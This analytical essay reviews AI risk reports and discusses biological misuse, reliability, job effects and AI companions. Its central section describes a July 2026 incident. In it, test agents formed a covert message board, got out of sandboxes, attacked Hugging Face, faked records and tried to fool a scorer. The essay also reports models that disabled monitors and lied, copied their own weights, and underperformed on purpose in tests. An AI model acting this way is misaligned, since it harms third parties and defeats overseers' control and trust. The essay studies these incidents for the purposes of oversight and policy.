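The first reason to include biological attacks is their severity. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 skilled forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, which amounts to 300 expected deaths that year if such an outbreak killed exactly 100,000 people. The forecast covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and is not an estimate of AI's contribution.

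The damage would also be impossible to undo, because a pathogen that has begun to spread can't be recalled the way a fraudster's bank account can be frozen. A review limited to misuse that has already been observed could include this risk only after the first attack.

Critics can reply that multiplying a small probability by an enormous number of deaths makes almost any harm look important. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, so the same calculation gives anything from 5 to 1,000 expected deaths. Transformer describes the warnings as resting on "limited evidence and theoretical problems". Fraud and sexual deepfakes already have victims, and the 2026 safety report gives them five pages, compared with seven for biological and chemical risks.

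The uncertainty is a good reason not to rank these harms by expected deaths, but a weaker reason to leave biological attacks out, because a review can report which parts of the risk researchers have tested and how the results changed expert opinion. The forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. When 65 of them answered again after learning the actual figure, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. They put the risk at 0.7% if a future trial were to find that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

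The objection about attention is harder to answer because pages and officials' time are limited. One partial answer is that several protections against biological attacks are useful even if AI adds little to the danger. Better disease surveillance and cleaner indoor air also help against natural outbreaks. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder for attackers to get material, whether or not they use a chatbot. But these protections don't help a teenager whose classmates have made fake nude pictures of her, so a review has no good reason to shorten its account of that harm to make room for a hypothetical one.

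A review could also say in advance what result would change its assessment. METR's author suggests that a gain of 15 percentage points would be informative. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 21.6% would require only about 80 people in each group by the formula above, roughly the size of the 2025 trial. Repeating that trial with current models would probably miss a doubling but have a good chance of detecting a change large enough to alarm governments.

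## Malfunctions: unreliable systems and the agents that attacked Hugging Face

AI systems can also do harm that nobody intended, usually by getting something wrong. Lawyers have cited court cases that a chatbot made up, and a chatbot has promised bereaved passengers a reduced fare that did not exist. But in July 2026 it became public that AI agents OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. The attack does not fit well into either the 2026 safety report's section on ordinary errors or its section on loss of control.

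### Ordinary failures

Bengio and colleagues define reliability as the extent to which an AI system works as its developer or user intends. The best-known failure is hallucination, in which a system confidently states invented facts. Systems also write faulty code, which can create security holes, and they give bad advice. Leading models can pass medical exams, but in one study models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

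Tests often miss such failures. In another study, models trained to sound warmer and more empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming a user's false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

Errors matter more when an agent acts on them. A person can check a chatbot's answer before using it, but an agent may send an email containing a mistake before anyone notices. In one documented case, an agent exposed a user's private picture by passing it to an outside tool.

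Mistakes also add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects an error has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. Real agents correct some of their errors, but they still fail more often as tasks get longer.

Developers can reduce the failure rate by letting a model look up facts in a database or by training it on difficult inputs. Systems became generally more reliable during 2025, but Bengio and colleagues know of no combination of methods that makes them reliable enough for critical uses.

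### What loss of control would require

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think loss of control could end in human extinction. Others think AI systems will never become capable enough, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

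To bring this about, an AI system would have to be able to carry out long plans without help, deceive people, evade monitoring, and keep running when someone tried to shut it down, for example by copying itself to other computers. It would also need a tendency to use these abilities against people's wishes. Somebody could instruct it to do so, but researchers worry more about misalignment, which means that a system has acquired goals that conflict with what its developers or users want. In a harmless example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

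The system's surroundings matter too. A customer-service chatbot has far fewer opportunities to cause trouble than an agent with access to a data centre.

By the end of 2025, researchers had seen early forms of some of these abilities. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own weights. But these models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and agents still lost track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues therefore concluded that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks".

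### The attack of July 2026

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could attack software. To reduce the danger, it ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in a shared internal service, asking whether other agents had found it. Agents began using the service as a message board, and by late May one had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. On 4 July the agents' activity took the service down. The security team repaired it, which also erased the message board. The people in charge did not understand how much the agents had been communicating, and testing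 resumed.

On 8 July agents set up a new board. Two researchers from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research later counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on it up to 13 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent an estimated tenth of all assignments on the board. Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though the experiments were likely to ruin their own task.

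About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% joined in. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

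Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The attack started to fade early on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at the same time, including those of all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later, without knowing who was responsible. Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to stop the tests,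 and the company announced its involvement on 21 July.

### What the agents were after

Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete. In each ExploitGym task, an agent has to use a particular software flaw to obtain a piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark.

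Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, inferred that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and started looking for ways to fool it. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked the method, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first day. Wijk and colleagues think the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI gives more weight to a search for solutions, though it also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag. Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits that behaviour better.

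How to prevent such attacks depends partly on why agents carry them out. Protecting the answers better would stop agents from stealing them, but not from attacking other systems to find out how a test works. Rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible would help in both cases.

The figures of 1,200 and 700 agents are best read as estimates because the investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the range of dates they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the incident. At least 96 of the transcripts contained records that agents had faked. The fakes the investigators found were small tests, but they may have missed more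 convincing ones.

### Other companies, other websites

The attack prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its past cybersecurity test runs, and it found three incidents in which its models had reached real systems, according to La República's *¿Sabías que una IA logró “escaparse” más de una vez en 2026?* (2026). The test environments should have been isolated, but someone had left the internet connection open by mistake. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real system for the fictional target of its test and accessed a database of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

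Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the first review missed it because Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reports that Meta found similar break-ins by its own models.

The UK's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to the newsletter TechLetters. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker describes the results as a growing problem of control.

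Other cases were closer to spam. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes how agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on a German message board when they were supposed to be retrieving information from the web. Reuters then found ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used in this way, including a teacher's chemistry site.

More serious reports followed in the autumn. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* lists a breach of an Australian government website and 53 images from ChatGPT users that agents had leaked online. The total in the title should be treated with some caution because many of the incidents came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could only complete by escaping.

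### Were these just badly designed tests?

Sceptics can point out that the July agents did what OpenAI had asked them to practise, which was attacking software. OpenAI had also given some of them impossible tasks and left out safeguards that its customers' versions have. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". La República calls the word "escape" a simplification because there is no evidence that the models consciously wanted to be free. In the British tests, the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so there was nothing to escape from.

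OpenAI's follow-up tests support part of this argument. When OpenAI added ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold. The company also estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier warnings. A better-run test might well have prevented the attack.

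But a configuration mistake explains Anthropic's first three incidents better than it explains OpenAI's. OpenAI had checked its sandbox, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. The agents that posted on the German site were not in a hacking test. Many agents in July also continued after writing that their actions were out of bounds, which is a fault in the models' behaviour rather than in the sandbox. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

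A hundredfold reduction may also be too small. Suppose 1% of agents would attack infrastructure without safeguards and 0.01% would with them. In a company running 50,000 agents, safeguards would then reduce the number of such agents from 500 to about five. Five could still be too many, since in July a single agent's request for help was enough to start the new board.

These agents attacked another company to get a better score on a test. The sceptics are probably right that they weren't pursuing a long-term plan against people, but it is worrying that they attacked without one. Ordinary work also gives agents goals that they can't always reach by permitted means. The Dwarkesh Podcast quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, as saying that this "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get".

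### A failure without a category

The attack had the effects of a cyberattack, and Hugging Face reported it to the police. But malicious use requires a person who intends the harm. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. A hospital that lost patient data to such agents would still need the same defences and repairs as if criminals had attacked it.

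It was not loss of control in the 2026 report's sense either, because OpenAI and Hugging Face regained control at a manageable cost. The table compares the abilities the report considers necessary for loss of control with what happened in July.

| Ability | Finding in the 2026 report | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone for long periods | Not yet feasible at the level required | Agents coordinated for about five days, though not always well |
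| Evading monitoring | Simple forms in laboratory settings | Agents faked some records, and OpenAI's security team did not discover the new board for 11 days |
| Surviving a shutdown | Only in certain laboratory settings | New agents rebuilt the erased board, but the attack faded when runs ended |

A severe loss of control would require AI systems to survive a shutdown, and the February conclusion still looks right on that point. But it already looks too reassuring about their ability to operate in coordination for long periods outside a simulation.

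Bengio and colleagues define loss of control by its outcome, so nobody can classify an incident until it is clear whether people can regain control. They treat less severe cases of unwanted behaviour as reliability problems, which puts the July attack in the same category as invented court cases and arithmetic mistakes. The category fits the attack poorly, because most reliability problems come from systems that aren't competent enough, whereas these agents did the wrong thing competently. More capable models may make fewer arithmetic mistakes but carry out more effective attacks.

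A strict definition reserves the term "loss of control" for catastrophic cases. If every agent that tried to leave a sandbox counted, the term would also cover tens of thousands of test runs. But a review could keep the strict definition and add a category for temporary or partial loss of control. The nuclear industry similarly uses a seven-level scale that classes events at the lower three levels as incidents and those at the upper four as accidents. A scale for AI could consider how long the agents acted without anyone in charge noticing, which systems they reached, and whether they resisted attempts to stop them.

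Without such a category, partial failures are also harder to count. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. OpenAI told ITPro that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

### Groups of agents and unreleased models

Bengio and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. In their section on reliability, they warned that agents working together can pass errors to each other, come into conflict or collude, and that agents built on the same model may all fail in the same way. But this discussion is short, and its documented example is a group of agents that failed to manage shared resources. They noted little evidence from systems in real use.

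The 1,200 agents in July raised a different concern because they cooperated too well. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. Testing the agents one at a time would have underestimated what they could do together.

It could also have overestimated how safe they were. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each one is safe alone, and that copies of a model may go wrong together. For example, the agent that paused until another posted "GO" might have passed as a cautious model if tested alone.

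The report also has little on the relevant risks of using AI inside laboratories. Bengio and colleagues mention that developers have more capable systems internally than the public can use, and they count AI research among the sensitive places to deploy an agent. But when they discuss failures of testing, they worry mainly that a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before a model's release, and one precaution they mention is to try a system in a sandbox first. The model that did most of the damage in July was never meant for release, and it did the damage during a test that was supposed to take place in a sandbox. A third edition of the report should treat testing and training as activities with risks of their own.

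### Models that recognise tests

The incidents are also relevant to how far anyone can trust test results. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, an ability often called evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 model, which sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task might be a test. In other experiments, models scored lower on tests of dangerous capabilities when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

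A simple calculation shows how much this can distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of real tasks, recognises a share a of its tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. The testers will then observe misbehaviour at a rate of:

observed rate = p × (1 − a)

If a model's true misbehaviour rate is 1%, but it recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in them, testers will observe a rate of 0.1%. More testing doesn't solve this. Testers who see no misbehaviour in 3,000 independent runs can normally be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. But if the model recognised 90% of those runs as tests, only 300 were informative, and the limit rises to about 1%. In practice, testers don't know what share of tests the model recognises, so they can't simply correct the result.

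The July agents, by contrast, behaved worse because they knew they were being tested, and put their effort into fooling the scorer. Opus 4.7 treated a real system as part of a test, which is the opposite of the mistake testers usually worry about. A model that has learned that targets are usually fictional may damage a real one.

Evaluation awareness affects other parts of a review because so much of their evidence comes from tests. A model that held back in a biology test could make developers think it needed fewer safeguards. If it held back in a laboratory trial with novices, AI would seem less helpful to them than it could be. A high score in a simulated cyberattack is more trustworthy than a low one, provided that testers have checked for cheating, because a model can hide an ability but can't succeed without it. Victim surveys and records of real attacks don't have this problem.

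Developers cannot depend on training models not to cheat or deceive in tests. Bengio and colleagues report that penalising such behaviour reduces it but can also produce models that hide it better. Testers can make their tests more realistic, but they also need to compare the results with records of how the same models behave in ordinary use. Developers hold most of those records, and outsiders rarely see them.

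## Systemic effects: young workers and users of AI companions

Harm from the wide deployment of AI rarely leaves a record like the one that let Hugging Face work out when the agents broke in and which servers they reached. No single event marks the harm, so nobody reports it. A graduate who can't find a first job, for example, has no way of knowing whether employers gave the work to a chatbot, preferred someone older or ran short of money.

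Such harms also tend to have several causes. Within three years, office staff began working from home, interest rates rose and OpenAI released ChatGPT. National surveys could help separate these causes, but they are published late or include too few young people in each occupation. Researchers often don't know who uses AI, so they rely on "exposure", an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed, but this does not measure how many will disappear.

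Both systemic risks in the 2026 report, to jobs and to human autonomy, have this problem. Researchers have studied the effects on jobs using the records of millions of workers, but they still disagree about the cause.

### The 19% gap

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from the records of the US payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used them to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and, for workers aged 22 to 25, compared the two most exposed groups with the other three.

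Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. The gap is:

1 − (0.89 / 1.10) ≈ 0.19

Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones. Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and the rest comes mainly from firms hiring fewer beginners rather than from layoffs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

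Some details point towards AI. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened since, long after interest rates peaked. Using data on how people use Anthropic's Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly hand tasks over to the model, and did not fall in the same way where they mainly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal. Occupations exposed to AI had boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. They have lost 30 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations since mid-2020, but about 13 of those points only reversed the pandemic boom.

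It is harder to decide whether to adjust for education. Among young workers, employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations was 18 points lower than in the least exposed fifth, but only 9 points lower after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. The smaller figure is a better estimate of AI's effect if something other than AI has hurt graduate jobs, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic. But AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, and the adjustment would then remove part of AI's effect.

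The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 2 points, and possibly zero, in a large Census Bureau survey, compared with 13 points in the ADP records. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, so the gap is probably real there. But ADP's sample leans towards large firms, and some young people may have found work at smaller ones, so the 19% figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole US economy.

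### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

If AI is replacing beginners, employers that use it should be hiring fewer of them than employers that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard tested this in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, across 7,000 workplaces, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared changes in pay and hours between chatbot users and similar workers who didn't use chatbots.

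The Danish study found almost no difference, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen in Denmark too, but it had fallen no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

Users' work had changed more than their pay. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output. Most users who saved time spent it on other parts of their job.

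This is strong evidence against a large direct effect by the end of 2024, when the records stop. It is weaker evidence about the effects of the more capable agents that came later. A comparison between workplaces can also miss an effect that reaches all of them. For example, an employer without chatbots might stop hiring beginners because it expects to need fewer of them soon, or because it now buys the work from a company that uses AI.

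### The case for remote work

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) puts much of the blame on remote work. Beginners need supervision and learn a lot from the people around them, so they are worth less to an employer whose staff work from home. The paper tests this with 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia.

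The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings. Software developers are near the top of both, and electricians are near the bottom. When AI exposure and suitability for remote work are analyzed separately, a rise of two standard deviations in either predicts a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When Lambert and Schindler put both measures into one model, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

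The timing also fits their explanation. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. OPB also reports a New York Fed analysis that found remote work, but not AI, helped explain rising unemployment among young graduates.

The effects of two measures this similar are hard to separate. In a simple model, a correlation of r between them multiplies the standard error of each estimate by 1/√(1 − r²), which is about 1.6 when r is 0.77. But the correlation makes both estimates less precise, so it can't explain why only the AI effect shrank. Poor measurement could explain it, because if the exposure scores were a bad guide to actual AI use, the remote work measure would pick up some of AI's effect. Lambert and Schindler simulated this and concluded that the scores would have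 to be implausibly inaccurate to produce the result.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues get a different answer from the ADP records. Adjusting for remote work only reduces their estimate from 18 points to 15. They also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They suspect the results differ because they used payroll records and workers' ages, while Lambert and Schindler relied on online CVs and job titles.

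The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* offers a simpler argument against AI as the cause. Unemployment has risen among young people with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. This suggests the job market is weak for some broader reason. AI could still have an additional effect, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap between more and less exposed jobs even in occupations with few graduates.

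### How these findings fit together

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they compare different things.

| | Comparison | Outcome | Data end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | More and less exposed occupations | Number of young employees | June 2026 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workers and workplaces with and without chatbots | Pay, hours and hiring | December 2024 |
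| Lambert and Schindler | Occupations, regions and firms | Junior share of new hires | 2025 |

Overall employment can remain healthy despite a large effect on young workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the exposed occupations in 2022. A 19% shortfall among these exposed young workers is at most about 1% of all jobs in the sample (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19).

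Hiring can also fall throughout an occupation without falling more at the firms that use chatbots, which would reconcile the Danish and American results. Remote work may have started a decline that AI has since made worse. The evidence up to 2024 fits a small role for AI better than a large one, but the widening since then is harder to dismiss.

Jobs that are high on either AI exposure or suitability for remote work, but low on the other, would help separate the explanations. Bank tellers and receptionists are fairly exposed to AI but can't work from home. Family therapists can work remotely but are less exposed. Among jobs that people can't do from home, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find slower growth for young workers in the more exposed ones, which supports the AI explanation. Another test would be whether firms that call their staff back to the office start hiring beginners again.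 The most useful data would combine Danish records of who uses AI with American payroll data from 2025 and 2026.

The answer matters for policy. Lambert and Schindler find their result encouraging because managers can learn to train beginners remotely. But better management would help much less if employers no longer needed beginners' work. Under either explanation, firms that train few people now will have fewer experienced staff in ten years.

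### Forecasts that barely overlap

Predictions of AI's economic effects differ far more than estimates of its effects so far. Humlum and Vestergaard contrast two predictions from 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years, or under 0.7% in total.

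These forecasts are about different quantities, but it is hard to see how AI could replace so many people while adding so little to productivity. Stable total employment in mid-2026 doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, because its five-year period runs until 2030.

Bengio and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear. The United Nations panel notes that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. It also warns that without investment in skills and labour-market institutions, AI could displace workers and shift wealth from labour to the owners of capital. The historical figure is encouraging about the long run, but it covers more than seventy years, so it offers little help to someone whose occupation shrinks within five years.

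### Relying on AI and losing skills

Human autonomy depends on the skill to judge a situation for oneself, which AI can weaken in more than one way.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and discount evidence against it. In one randomised experiment, 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI system, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Having a person check an AI system's work is a common safeguard, but it may fail if the person is busy and can agree with one click.

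Skills can also decline for lack of practice. In a clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after they had started using it. The finding is worrying for any hospital whose AI system might break down, but other changes over that period, such as a different mix of patients, could explain the drop. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors would recover the skill with practice.

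The evidence on critical thinking is weaker. In a study of 666 people, heavier users of AI tools rated their own critical thinking lower on a questionnaire. AI may have made them less critical, or less critical people may use it more. People who think carefully might also rate their own habits more harshly.

Some loss of skill is acceptable in exchange for convenience, as with mental arithmetic and calculators. It becomes dangerous when people still need the skill to notice the system's mistakes. Organisations can test for this with "reliance drills", which check whether employees depend too much on AI. Making everyone do more of the work themselves would be a more reliable safeguard, but would give up much of the benefit.

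### Agreement and attachment

Sycophancy is a system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. One likely cause is that developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people often prefer an answer that agrees with them. A user who asks whether a friend has treated them badly may get support for a one-sided account and feel better, and a satisfaction survey would record this as a success.

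The danger is greater for people with delusions, because a chatbot may encourage them when they may need to be contradicted. The UN panel reports that sycophantic behaviour "has been linked to several severe mental health incidents", including deaths. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had found no clear evidence that using chatbots causes any particular mental health problem. Both statements can be true, because individual cases show that a chatbot was involved, and perhaps what it wrote, but not what would have happened without it.

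Cause and effect are harder to separate for AI companions, which are chatbots designed for emotional engagement. Some now have tens of millions of users. In a survey of 404 regular users, the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity, though some people wanted company. Several studies associate heavy use with more loneliness and less contact with other people. Others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect.

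Lonely people have more reason to use AI companions, so use and loneliness would be associated even if companions did no harm. Studies also suggest that people with existing mental health problems use AI more heavily. The effect could also run both ways, with loneliness leading people to use companions and that use leading to fewer evenings with friends.

Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning volunteers to use an AI companion, or a more or less agreeable version of one, and following them for a year. Little long-term research of this kind exists. An outright ban would also have drawbacks, because specialist chatbots designed for mental health care have produced small to moderate improvements in depression and are available at any hour.

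### Small rates in large populations

OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. For signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania, the figure is 0.07%. Both rates sound negligible, but the number of people affected also depends on the number of users:

people affected = users × rate

Bengio and colleagues put the second group at about 490,000 people, which implies 700 million weekly ChatGPT users. With that many users, 1.05 million people would show signs of heightened attachment. If ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and the rate stayed the same, 1.8 million people would show these signs.

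OpenAI's estimate of about 0.15% is very sensitive to detection errors. Suppose only 0.05% of users were too attached, and OpenAI's method found all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else. It would still report about 0.15%, but only 350,000 of the 1.05 million people flagged would be real cases. Outsiders cannot check for such errors without the underlying conversations.

Nor does either number show how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Any group of 700 million includes many people with psychosis who would be ill without it. The number of cases it causes is:

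additional cases = users × (rate with ChatGPT − rate without it)

ChatGPT would account for 70,000 of the 490,000 cases if the crisis rate among the same people would have been 0.06% without it, and for none if the rate would have been 0.07%. Nobody has measured the rate without ChatGPT. All 490,000 people may still be consulting a chatbot when a bad answer could do serious damage, so how it responds to them matters whatever made them ill.

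For each systemic risk, a review should report how many people show signs of harm, how serious the harm usually is, and what share of it AI has probably caused, although nobody can yet estimate that share for AI companions. Neither the number of people nor the severity is enough alone. A review that ranked risks only by the severity of a single case would put emotional attachment to AI companions near the bottom, far below a biological attack, and might leave it out. Ranking only by the number of people affected would put it near the top, although many of them may have suffered little.

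## The UN panel's report: benefits, rights and inequality between countries

Bengio's team narrowed the International AI Safety Report in 2026 and left the broader concerns to the UN panel. The panel's first report, published in July 2026, covers many of them, including AI's benefits, human rights, children, languages and the uneven distribution of AI between countries. None of these has its own section in the 2026 safety report. The UN report is weaker on bias and the environment, where it has warnings but few measurements, and it barely mentions copyright.

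### Seven domains and a promise of balance

The panel wrote its report in about three months, during which it met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. In its press release, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promises a first comprehensive report in 2027. The preliminary findings fall into seven domains.

| Domain | Main conclusion |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | AI is moving from recognising patterns to reasoning and acting, faster than tests and rules can follow |
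| Societal applications | AI built for one task has measurable benefits where staff and infrastructure are ready for it |
| Economic implications | Productivity gains require investment in skills and reorganisation, and nobody knows who will receive them |
| Security, systems and environment | AI is developing faster than people can reduce its risks |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Rules should cover how systems target and amplify content, as well as the content itself |
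| Culture, autonomy and child safety | AI systems carry mostly English-speaking assumptions, and children face greater risks than adults |
| Management, governance and reliability | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure real-world effects |

The United Nations panel calls its analysis balanced, meaning that it evaluates data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". Balance in this sense doesn't require equal space for benefits and risks, and only the report's second domain is mainly about benefits. The panel says it covers only some of the most pressing opportunities and risks, but it doesn't explain how it chose them.

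In section 4.2, a single paragraph on the scope of its mandate, the panel excludes military AI and autonomous weapons because the General Assembly limited its work to the non-military domain. It also excludes the malicious use of chemical and biological technology to the extent that this concerns the military domain. That would presumably rule out a state's weapons programme but not an attack by a terrorist group. The panel lists attacks by non-state groups among its evidence gaps, saying that AI is lowering the expertise these groups need but that the size of the risk is poorly understood.

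### What counts as a benefit

To measure a benefit or a harm of AI, researchers have to work out what would have happened without it. Some of the UN panel's examples come closer to this than others. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use the results. These figures show that biologists find the system useful, but not how many drugs exist because of it.

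In "self-driving" laboratories, AI helps choose experiments and machines carry them out. The panel reports in its detailed findings that such laboratories have collected data on materials more than ten times as fast as before. In its summary, the panel describes this as a tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery, which is a larger claim because a laboratory could collect ten times as much data and still find few useful materials.

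The best-known health example is from India, where AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The UN panel says this saved thousands of people's sight, and stresses that a care network was already in place to treat them. A simplified formula shows why the network matters:

people treated in time = people screened × share with the disease × share detected × share who get treatment

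Suppose 5% of the 600,000 needed treatment and the AI system found 90% of them. (These percentages are invented.) If 80% of the patients it found were treated, 21,600 people would benefit. If only 20% were treated, 5,400 would. At that 20% treatment rate, raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% would help just 540 more people. A health ministry in a country with few eye clinics would therefore do better to spend its money on clinics than on a more accurate algorithm.

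Local adaptation can matter as much as follow-up care. One AI assistant in a national health app was right in 93% of first assessments of patients, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product, so it made mistakes less than half as often.

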